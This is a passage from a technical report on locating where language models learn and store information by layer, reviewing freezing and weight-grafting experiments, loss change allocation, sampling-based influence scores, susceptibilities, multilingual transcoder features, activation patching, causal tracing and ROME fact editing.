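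Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) came closest to testing layer shares in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, which has 32 layers, on two sets of 20 invented facts. One set gave people's home cities, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the test asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. The other set named the mayors of cities, and the test asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain landmark. Both tests required the model to combine a new fact with something it already knew.

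To find which parts of the model had learned the facts, the researchers calculated an "informative score" for each component $C$:

$$I_C=\frac{\partial R}{\partial W_C}\cdot(W'_C-W_C)$$

$R$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, and $W_C$ and $W'_C$ are the component's weights before and after fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues note that the score is related to influence functions for single components. In the terms of the earlier two-layer examples, it is a split by movement, using the actual change in the weights during training instead of the change an influence formula predicts.

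Scores for the home-city facts were high in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the positions of the person's name. Scores for the mayor facts were high in the late MLPs, at the last position before the answer. The researchers tested this pattern by freezing either the first 24 layers or the last 8 during fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, they trained all the layers and then reset one of these groups to its original weights.

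The table shows the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best and guessing would give about 9.5.

| Treatment | Home-city facts | Language questions | Mayor facts | Landmark questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All layers trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
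| First 24 reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| No training | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The informative scores correctly predicted which group of layers mattered for each type of question. Answering the language questions required changes in the first 24 layers, where the model could retrieve the city before retrieving its language. The landmark questions required changes in the last 8 layers, because the model had to identify the city before it could use the new fact about the mayor.

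Learning the facts themselves depended less on particular layers. Resetting the first 24 layers after training damaged recall of the home-city facts, which shows that the model had stored much of this information there. But when those layers were frozen from the start, the last 8 learned the facts perfectly. A group of layers can therefore hold most of a change learned in ordinary training, even if the model could learn it without training those layers. Feng and colleagues suggest editing a model's facts at every depth, so that the model can use them in more ways.

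The experiment has limits as a test of influence scores. The informative scores use the fine-tuned weights, so the researchers could calculate them only after training. The two groups of layers were also large and unequal, and the researchers did not compare the size of a group's score with that of the effect lost. The ability to answer the indirect questions depended on the learning rate and was weaker in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

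### Which weights can learn a fact

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, froze types of weights instead of layers. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and measured its accuracy on the new facts after training:

| Weights trained | Accuracy on new facts |
| --- | --- |
| All | 94.6% |
| All MLP matrices | 94.1% |
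| MLP input matrices only | 24.2% |
| MLP output matrix only | 8.6% |
| All attention matrices | 1.0% |

These results support Grosse and colleagues' decision to compute influence from MLP weights alone, at least for simple facts. Training only the attention weights taught the model almost none of the new facts, and freezing them made almost no difference. This may not hold for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues found that training all the attention weights in models with 7 and 8 billion weights still caused the models to forget old facts, and they attribute this forgetting to the learning of new ones.

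The effects of the MLP's matrices do not add up when measured separately. The input and output matrices reached a combined 33% when trained separately, but 94% when trained together. Freezing the input matrices loses 91% of the MLP's accuracy and freezing the output matrix loses 74%, for a total of 165%. Part of this mismatch may come from using accuracy, which counts a fact only when the model gets it right, so two partial improvements can each leave the accuracy unchanged.

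### Moving trained weights between models

Weight grafting copies selected weights from a trained model into another model with the same architecture. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), Nief, Reber and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared in films together. They then ran the original models, swapping in fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions.

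Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those positions recovered almost none of it. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. The model could either add the new information while processing the name or retrieve it just before answering.

Nief and colleagues traced the late lookup in Gemma and Llama to specific weights. They compared a model that had learned the relevant facts with one that had learned only the format of the sentences. At the last token, most of the difference came from the attention output matrices and MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. This agrees with the upper-layer influence profiles that Grosse and colleagues found for simple facts. But the late lookup was much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia, so the same facts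 could have different influence profiles in different models.

Grafting a whole model's weights at one position also separates effects that a layer profile combines. The same MLP matrix processes every token, so its layer share includes both the effect of its changes at the actor's name and their effect at the last token.

Adding a head's later training to an early model can also have a large effect. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be Mary. Early in training, Pythia models prefer John. Copying the fully trained weights of one attention head into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement the model makes by the end of training. Copying another head might recover just as much, so these percentages aren't shares of a total.

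Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, came closer to testing a prediction about layers. For six pairs of models, they compared activations before and after training for reasoning, and chose the consecutive layers whose relationship to the rest of the network had changed most. They then copied those layers from the reasoning model into a third, instruction-trained version of the model.

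The grafts raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Grafts of the same width placed elsewhere helped less the less they overlapped the chosen layers, and those with no overlap lowered accuracy on average. The chosen layers were not the ones with the largest weight changes. Across layers, the median correlation between the activation measure and the size of the weight change was −0.014. Grafts placed where the weights had changed most gave lower average accuracy for every model and problem set.

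This is a useful warning for anyone who locates learning by how far weights have moved, but the predictions came from activations rather than influence scores. The results also depend on both what the grafted layers learned and how well they work with the other model's layers.

### A test of predicted layer shares

No one appears to have predicted a layer profile from influence scores and then checked it by freezing layers. Askari and colleagues have shown that layer totals are practical to compute for open models with 7 billion weights. A test could work as follows:

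1. Choose some documents and a query. Compute the documents' layer terms at the checkpoint where further training will start.
2. Continue training with and without the documents. The difference in the completion's log-probability is their total effect.
3. Repeat both runs with one group of layers frozen. Both are necessary because freezing layers also changes what the model learns from its other data.
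4. Compare the fraction of the effect lost with the group's predicted share, and repeat for every group.

Even an accurate calculation of each layer's own term would not guarantee a match. The earlier two-layer network shows why. Both layers have curvature 1 and gradients of 1, so each has a predicted share of 50% under the block-diagonal approximation, but the effect of freezing one layer depends on the curvature between them:

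| Link between layers | Effect with both free | Effect with one frozen | Effect lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1 | 5% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| −0.9 | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The test would therefore check the assumption that makes the split possible. If the losses for all groups added up to much less than 100%, that would mean the layers could replace one another, as they did for Feng and colleagues' home-city facts. If they added up to much more than 100%, that would mean the layers depended on one another, as Kaplan and colleagues' MLP matrices did.

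Two variations would help explain a mismatch, because for small changes their losses add up to the total effect:

- **Blocking the documents' gradients in one group.** The group continues to learn from other data, so this measures the split by entry.
- **Replacing one group's final weights** with those from the run without the documents. This measures the split by movement.

The effect of freezing a layer also depends on the length of training. After one small step of plain gradient descent, freezing a layer removes exactly its TracIn term, because changes in one layer have not yet affected the updates to the others. Curvature between layers can affect the result only over more steps, so the test should measure the effect at several points during training.

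A retraining experiment would also need many random seeds, because its effect can vary with the seed. In a two-layer model in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), freezing the first layer for the first 1,000 steps made the model learn addition 8,000 steps sooner in one run, but later in a run with another seed.

To test the claim about themes, researchers could choose two sets of documents with similar total influence on the same query, one related to it by theme and the other by wording. They would freeze only the MLP weights in the middle layers, since the original profiles cover only MLP weights. If the middle layers carry themes, freezing these weights should reduce the thematic documents' effect by a larger fraction than the other set's.

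## Splits that avoid inverting a curvature matrix

Some methods that don't ignore curvature between layers still find depth patterns in influence scores, which suggests that ignoring it is not the only cause of these patterns. These methods either measure the change in loss along the whole path of training, or sample weights near the trained model and observe which losses rise and fall together. TracIn also avoids the approximation, but it estimates the effect of each training step from the slope of the loss at the start of the step. Researchers have not yet used the path and sampling methods to compare the texts that different layers link.

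### Dividing the loss along the training path

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced Loss Change Allocation, which divides the change in loss during training among the network's weights. If training moves the weights along a path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$L(\theta_T)-L(\theta_0)=\int \nabla L(\theta)\cdot d\theta=\sum_i\int \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,d\theta_i$$

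The dot product is a sum over weights, so each weight gets its own integral, and the integrals add up exactly to the total. A layer's allocation is the sum of its weights' allocations. Lan and colleagues say that a weight helps when its allocation is negative, meaning that its movement lowered the loss, and hurts when its allocation is positive.

Every path between the same two points gives the same total, but the split depends on the path. Suppose the loss is $-w_1w_2$ and both weights go from 0 to 1, so the loss falls by 1. If $w_1$ moves first, $w_2$ gets all the credit, because the loss doesn't change while $w_2$ is 0. If $w_2$ moves first, $w_1$ gets all the credit, and if both move together at the same speed, each gets half. Where two layers interact, the method therefore divides the credit according to the path the weights took, while the block-diagonal approximation ignores the interaction.

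The simplest estimate of an allocation multiplies the gradient at the start of a training step by the parameters' movement during that step. In Lan and colleagues' networks, this overstated the total fall in loss by 75% to more than 4,000%, because the loss tended to curve upwards along the path. They instead averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and subdivided the step where necessary. This reduced the total error to below 0.3%. TracIn uses the simple estimate, so its terms could be too large in the same way. Pruthi and colleagues found that single-step estimates correlated closely with the real changes, but a correlation would not reveal a consistent overestimate.

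### Layers that hurt and layers that learn together

Lan and colleagues applied the method to four small image classifiers. At a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss reduced it, and individual weights reduced it about half the time. In the 20-layer ResNet-20, weights changed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Many seemed to oscillate around a low point in the loss, lowering it on the way down and raising it when momentum carried them up the other side. A layer's total is therefore a sum of positive and negative contributions that largely cancel.

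In ten runs of ResNet-20 with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers raised the training loss on balance, while all the others lowered it. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values removed its contribution to the loss, but the final loss was no better because the other layers, especially its neighbours, lowered the loss by less. Freezing the last layer did improve the final loss. In another network, AllCNN, the last layer also raised the loss, yet freezing it made the final loss worse. An allocation that is exact for one training run can therefore fail to predict the effect of freezing a layer.

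The researchers suspected that the last layer's updates came too late, because with their momentum setting each update used gradients that were nine steps old on average. When they reduced this lag for the last layer alone, its allocation moved steadily from hurting to helping, and neighbouring layers eventually began to hurt. A layer's share can therefore depend on optimiser settings as well as on the data. With this optimiser, every layer helped in two simpler networks that classified handwritten digits, but the last layer hurt in a ResNet trained on the same digits.

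Layers also tended to learn at the same training steps. For each digit, the researchers found the 20 steps at which each layer of a three-layer classifier contributed its largest local falls in loss. All three layers peaked on the same step an average of 9.4 times, compared with 0.4 when the researchers randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps. One possible reason is that a useful batch of examples improves several layers at once. If so, it would be hard to tell from the timing of an improvement which layer learned from the batch.

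### A depth profile for a translation model

Lan and colleagues' method needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which is too slow for most language models. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, estimated this gradient from a fresh batch of examples, which only doubled training time. On a sample of 10,000 sentences, small enough for the full calculation, both versions ranked the parts of the model in nearly the same order.

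Their transformers translated between German and English, using an encoder stack to read the source sentence and a decoder stack to write the translation. They averaged the allocations over the weights in each part so that large parts wouldn't score higher just because of their size. The first and last layers contributed most in the encoder, while higher layers contributed more in the decoder. Word embeddings and the output matrix contributed very little.

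This depth pattern in a transformer was found without approximating curvature, but neither stack has a peak in the middle. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on their translation queries was concentrated in the middle layers. The two results don't directly conflict, because Zhu and colleagues divided the fall in average loss since the start of training among the layers, while Grosse and colleagues divided the influence of a few texts on one completion at the end of training. Much of the fall in average loss probably came from learning common words and simple grammar. Zhu and colleagues also used the simple estimate that had large errors in Lan and colleagues' networks, and they checked only the effect of sampling batches.

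### A table of examples and layers

Loss Change Allocation can also measure the loss on one class or one example. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) divides each example's change in loss among directions of high curvature instead of single weights. In a small model that learned addition, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that matched the position of the digit being predicted. Grouping them by loss along particular directions also produced groups that reflected the skill of carrying a digit. This split shows which examples' loss fell when the weights changed, but not which training examples caused the change.

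To find the cause, researchers would have to split the movement itself. In plain gradient descent, the movement at step $t$ is a sum with one part for each example $z$ in the batch. Let $\Delta_{\ell,t}(z)$ be that example's part in layer $\ell$, and let $\bar g_{\ell,t}$ be the gradient of the query's loss in that layer, averaged along the step. Each example then has one entry per layer:

$$T(z,\ell)=\sum_t \bar g_{\ell,t}\cdot\Delta_{\ell,t}(z)$$

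Summing the table over layers gives each example's total contribution, and summing it over examples gives each layer's. The whole table adds up to the change in the query's loss during training. This method is TracIn computed at every step, with a better gradient for the query.

Computing the query gradients would take little computation for a single query. Most of the extra computation comes from calculating a separate product for every training example, whereas ordinary training needs only the sum of their gradients. Researchers would also have to choose their queries before training or replay the run later, because saving a large model after every step would take too much storage. Momentum requires some extra tracking because it spreads one example's effect over many later steps.

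The table would still leave out indirect effects. A text that helps form an induction head gets no credit for what the model learns from later texts through that head. Retraining the model without the text would measure this effect too.

### Three routes for a learning signal

A layer's update can also combine signals from several token positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated these signals to explain why models represent information that doesn't help with the next token. Take a feature, meaning a direction in the residual stream, at one position and layer. The gradient divides exactly into three parts:

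- **Direct:** the signal from predicting the next token, along paths through the residual stream at that position and layer.
- **Pre-cached:** the signal from predicting later tokens, which reaches the same point through attention.
- **Shared:** the signal along all other paths. It can still affect the feature because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

The researchers trained a small transformer and fitted a linear probe to find the feature's direction in the finished model. They then retrained the transformer from scratch with the same random seed and data order. At every step, they measured how far each part of the update moved the feature towards its final value and added up the results. For the Adam optimiser, they kept a separate running average of each part of the gradient, so the parts still added up to the full update.

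One model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't, yet the model represented both kinds. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each route on those representations:

| Route | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
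| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct signal was indistinguishable from zero for squares with no effect on the next move. The model learned to represent these squares mostly through weights it also used at other positions, and later moves contributed less.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached signal from later tokens during training worsened prediction, raising the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could still recover parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as before, so the model didn't need that signal to learn simple syntax.

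Rofin and colleagues did not split their scores by the layer of the weights, though they could have done so without further approximation because each score is a sum over weights. The routes could also produce depth patterns unrelated to curvature. After the last attention operation, a position can affect only its own next-token prediction, so the gradient for the last layer's MLP comes entirely from direct signals, while lower MLPs also receive signals from later tokens. This would make the top of the network more sensitive to exact next words whichever curvature matrix the analyst used. In the Othello model, the probes' advantage on squares that affected the next move grew with depth, which fits this account.

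### Sampling weights near the trained model

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse curvature matrix with random sampling. The method takes further small training steps from the trained weights $w^*$, adding random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$ at each step. Along the way, it records the loss on the training text and the loss on the query. If the two losses rise and fall together, a change that improves one usually improves the other, so the text should help with the query.

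In this report's sign convention, the score is the covariance

$$\mathcal I=\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\ell_q(w),\,\ell_m(w)\big)$$

where $\ell_q$ and $\ell_m$ are the losses on the query and the training text. The weights $w$ come from a distribution proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k \ell_k(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The sum runs over the training set, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights are pulled toward $w^*$. Weights that fit the training data badly or lie far from $w^*$ are therefore unlikely.

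The paper relates this to the ordinary formula by treating the total loss as roughly quadratic near $w^*$. The sampled weights then have covariance $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. A small movement $\Delta$ changes the two losses by about $q^\top\Delta$ and $r^\top\Delta$, so their covariance is $q^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}r$, the damped influence score with the full Hessian. The method includes curvature between layers because linked weights move together in the samples. In the earlier two-layer network, it would give the true score of 1/3 instead of the 1/2 from the block-diagonal approximation.

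In retraining tests on a small image classifier, the method performed about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million weights, probably because sampling is harder there. The results depend on settings such as $\gamma$, and researchers don't yet know how best to choose them.

For individual tokens in Pythia-2.8B, the strongest links included "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". Links based on meaning therefore appear without a block-diagonal approximation. But this experiment sampled only attention weights, and the paper doesn't compare layers.

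In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the same scores to show that influence can change sign during training. A small network learned the properties of animals and plants, starting with the broadest categories. The training example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but interfered once it began separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. A layer profile from the end of training could miss both the early help and the later interference.

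The simplest way to get a score for one layer from this method is to vary only that layer's weights, but this brings back the restriction that all other layers stay frozen. In the two-layer network, the first weight has a variance of 2/3 when both weights vary and 1/2 when the second is fixed. Sampling one layer at a time gives scores of 1/2 and 0, the same as the block-diagonal terms.

To keep the links, researchers could vary all the weights and compute the covariance between $q_\ell^\top\Delta_\ell$, the change in the query's loss due to layer $\ell$'s movement, and the loss on the training text. For small movements this gives the split by movement, which is 2/3 and −1/3 in the example. This takes little extra work once the samples exist, since it needs only the query's gradient at $w^*$ and one product per layer for each sample.

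### How single heads respond to data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used sampling to measure how parts of a model respond to changes in the data. They call this response a susceptibility. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, it is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big)$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, $L$ is the average loss on ordinary text, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in $L$ when only the component's weights move away from their trained values.

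The researchers say that a head "expresses" a token when small changes to the head that damage the model in general also make that token less likely. The susceptibility, minus the head's average over all tokens, is then negative. If the same changes make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head "suppresses" the token.

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They measured each head's response to 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, then looked for the main patterns of variation in each layer:

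| Pattern in the data | Heads involved | Share of variation, first and second layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts of words and spaces, against word endings | All heads, about equally | 95% and 99% |
| Repeated sequences, against word endings | Induction circuit, against the other heads | 1.8% and 0.4% |
| Closing brackets | Mostly heads known to match brackets | 0.7% and 0.1% |

In all four models, trained from different seeds, the induction circuit expressed repeated sequences while the other heads suppressed them. Earlier work had identified the same circuit by removing heads, so susceptibilities can detect real differences in what heads do. But the patterns that distinguish heads account for only a few percent of the variation.

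*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that the heads' responses also sort tokens similarly across four seeds. *Patterning* (2026) tested the link with the induction circuit by changing the training data. Giving repeated sequences more weight made the circuit form earlier and more strongly, and suppressing those sequences prevented the circuit from forming. This is stronger evidence for the link than a susceptibility alone, though the changed data could have affected any of the model's weights.

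Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to Pythia-14M. They measured responses to 780,000 tokens and found 510 clusters of tokens that affected the heads in similar ways. One contained "thus" and "therefore", and another variable names in mathematics. Of the 12 groups they highlight, seven consist of a single repeated token in similar contexts and five contain different tokens with a common role. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

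Susceptibilities have the same restriction as one-layer sampling, because $\phi_C$ holds every weight outside the component fixed. If two heads could compensate for each other's changes, their separate susceptibilities would not show this. However, one average in Baker and colleagues' calculation comes from samples in which all the weights vary. It is the same for every head, which may partly explain why the first pattern is so uniform.

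Susceptibilities also don't add up to an influence score. At a minimum of the average loss, the slope is zero, so for small changes $\phi_C$ depends only on curvature. The slope of the token's loss, which an influence score depends on, therefore drops out of the covariance to a first approximation.

No study using these methods appears to have tested whether middle layers link texts by theme while the outer layers match words. Zhu and colleagues compared layers but not the training texts that were influential through each one. Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens using all the heads together, and the two-layer model in *Structural Inference* has no middle layers. A test with susceptibilities could group the heads of a larger model by depth, then check whether the middle heads respond similarly to different words with the same role. Baker and colleagues put the cost of measuring all 384 heads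 at about $2,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

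## What interpretability studies find at each depth

Interpretability researchers have studied how layers at different depths behave by running a trained model and reading or changing its activations, without using the training data. If the middle layers link texts by theme, their activations should depend more on a text's meaning than on its exact words. Translation is a good test of this, because a sentence and its Arabic translation have the same meaning but almost no tokens in common.

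### Features shared between languages

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of models that had learned five languages. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It does this with a large set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can help reconstruct the output of that layer and all later ones.

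The researchers trained four 12-layer models with about 178 million weights each. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. For each feature $f$, they calculated the fraction $p_l$ of its activity that came from each language $l$, and measured how evenly the activity was spread:

$$H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l\log p_l$$

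A feature scores 0 if it responds to only one language, 0.43 if it responds equally to two, and 1 if it responds equally to all five.

In all four models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern, as did a model trained without any English, whose scores peaked in layers 5 and 6. The shared features therefore don't depend on English as a common language. A set of four-layer models didn't have the pattern, and they may be too shallow for it.

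The layers near the input and output handled particular words. Arabic words often reached the model in small fragments, which the first few layers put back together. Near the output, a few features were active on at least half of all tokens in their language. When the researchers switched off one language's late features and added another's, the right word in the new language moved well up the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

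These results fit the influence pattern, except possibly in small models. Grosse and colleagues found that English texts had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish queries in their 810-million-parameter model, yet Harrasse and colleagues found shared features in models less than a quarter of that size. The training data may explain the difference, because even the most English-heavy of Harrasse and colleagues' models saw 2.5% of its text in each other language. Two translations could also have similar activations but need different corrections, in which case neither would influence the other much.

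### Copying activations from English

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the model's answer. A researcher stores an activation from a run on one input, then substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on a second input. If the answer changes to match the first input, the activation contained information that the answer depends on.

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) used patching on multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The questions covered reading comprehension in French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai; story endings in Hindi and Spanish; and common-sense reasoning in Italian and Thai.

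The model got 148 of the 900 reading questions right in English but wrong in Italian. Copying the English activation at layer 14 of 32, at the second-last token of the prompt, corrected 68.9% of the Italian answers. Part of this effect could come from the activation containing the letter of the right answer. As a control, copying activations from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer. More than half of the effect therefore depended on what the question was about.

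Patches at this token did little in the first 13 layers or after about layer 25, by which point the answer in the Italian run was already set. Other languages gave similar results. In 30 of 33 comparisons of unpatched activations, a question's activations were closer to those of its English version when the model answered correctly in both languages than when it answered correctly only in English. The difference was statistically significant in only eight comparisons.

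Patching locates information less precisely than a layer's influence term is meant to. A successful patch at layer 14 shows only that the information is present by that depth, and the weights in any lower layer could have put it there.

### Causal tracing

Grosse and colleagues cite a different kind of patching study as support for their result. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

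1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually spoils the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored activation at a chosen layer and token.

The effect of that activation is the rise in the correct answer's probability between the second and third runs. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 and the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at a second site, in the last layers at the final token of the prompt.

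Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties as the model reads its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. They tested this by rewriting facts in a single layer. Their method, ROME, treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a lookup table and changes one entry:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$$

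Here $k$ is the MLP's internal activation for the subject, $C$ is the covariance of such activations over ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is chosen to produce the new fact. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18.

ROME's edit has the same form as the update in a K-FAC influence score. For one token position, that update is proportional to $S^{-1}g\,(A^{-1}a)^\top$, and for the matrix ROME edits, the input covariance $A$ equals $C$ up to scale. Both methods therefore give more weight to the parts of an activation that are unusual for ordinary text.

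### Simple facts and the upper layers

Grosse and colleagues say their middle-layer results align with evidence from tracing that models "localize knowledge to the middle layers", but "middle" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two studies. If GPT-2 XL's layers are divided into thirds, as in the influence study, layer 15 is at the top of the lower third. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME's default is layer 6, well inside the lower third. However, relative depth may not carry over between models of such different sizes.

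The findings also conflict on query type. Tracing examined simple facts, the kind of query for which Grosse and colleagues found influence concentrated in the upper layers.

Both results could still be right, because they concern different token positions. The tracing peak is at the subject's name, while an influence score adds up contributions from every position, including the end of the prompt. There, texts with the same answer should have similar error signals near the top of the network. Adding noise to the subject also can't reveal knowledge that the model uses without reading the subject. Weight-grafting experiments by Nief and colleagues support the idea of two sites, since some models could add a new fact either at the name or just before the answer. Splitting the query's gradient by position as well as layer would test this explanation. If it is correct, the part from the last subject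 token should peak lower in the network than the part from the end of the prompt.

Later tracing results make the comparison less certain. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many factual traces don't show the division between MLPs in the middle layers and attention near the top. An average over 1,000 facts can have a clear peak even if individual facts vary this much.

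Tracing doesn't consistently locate abstract material in the middle layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared different expressions of the same rule in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while specific instances peaked in layers 13 to 15, the reverse of the order expected if the middle layers specialised in abstraction.

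### Whether editing confirms a location

Meng and colleagues took successful edits as evidence that they had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at various layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

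The tracing effect barely predicted edit success. The correlation between them was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate probably contributes to these figures. Success averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But other editing methods gave similar results, as did tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3% of the variation. It did best on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to answer correctly despite noise added to the subject.

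Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Feng and colleagues found that upper layers learned facts perfectly when the lower layers, which normally hold them, were frozen, which is consistent with this. Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers use tracing and editing to answer different questions, so a failed prediction about editing doesn't show that the trace is wrong.

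*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. Suppose an MLP has two internal units, and only the second affects later layers. One prompt gives the activations $(1,0)$ and another gives $(-1,0)$. Copying the whole activation from the first prompt to the second changes only the first unit, so the output stays the same. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ changes the second prompt's activation to $(0,1)$. This changes the output, even though the second unit was 0 for both prompts.

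Patching a model's activations along one direction, using values from another prompt, can turn on a pathway that neither prompt normally uses. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers, the patch's effect almost vanished. They also showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to changes along a single direction of this kind.

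Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion by searching for the best edit at each location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the full model, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defend localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, but find the layers in a different way. To edit facts about which sport an athlete plays, they used simple classifiers on the activations to find the layers where the sport first becomes readable, then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. To check whether the old facts were gone, they retrained the edited models on half of those facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts, compared with up to 63% when they chose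 the weights by causal tracing.

Guo and colleagues think tracing tends to select components that turn a recalled fact into an answer, so editing those components hides the fact without removing it. Their relearning test distinguished the methods on only one of their tasks. On the others, the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all.

### Layer gradients as a guide to editing

One reply to Hase and colleagues uses a score closely related to influence. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, choose the layer $\ell$ with the largest value of

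$$\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(Q_i,K_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L(Q_i,K'_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is a prompt, $K_i$ the model's current answer and $K'_i$ the desired one. This is a TracIn layer term for a single checkpoint, summed over prompts, with the current statement in place of a training example. On GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way gave better overall results than those chosen by tracing in almost every test, by about 2% on average. They also beat randomly chosen layers.

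This is evidence that layer terms can predict where changing the weights will work well, but it has little bearing on themes. The two texts in each product share a prompt, so their activations are identical until the answers begin. The score can't show whether a layer links texts that use different words. It also depends on the scale of each layer's weights, as all TracIn terms do.

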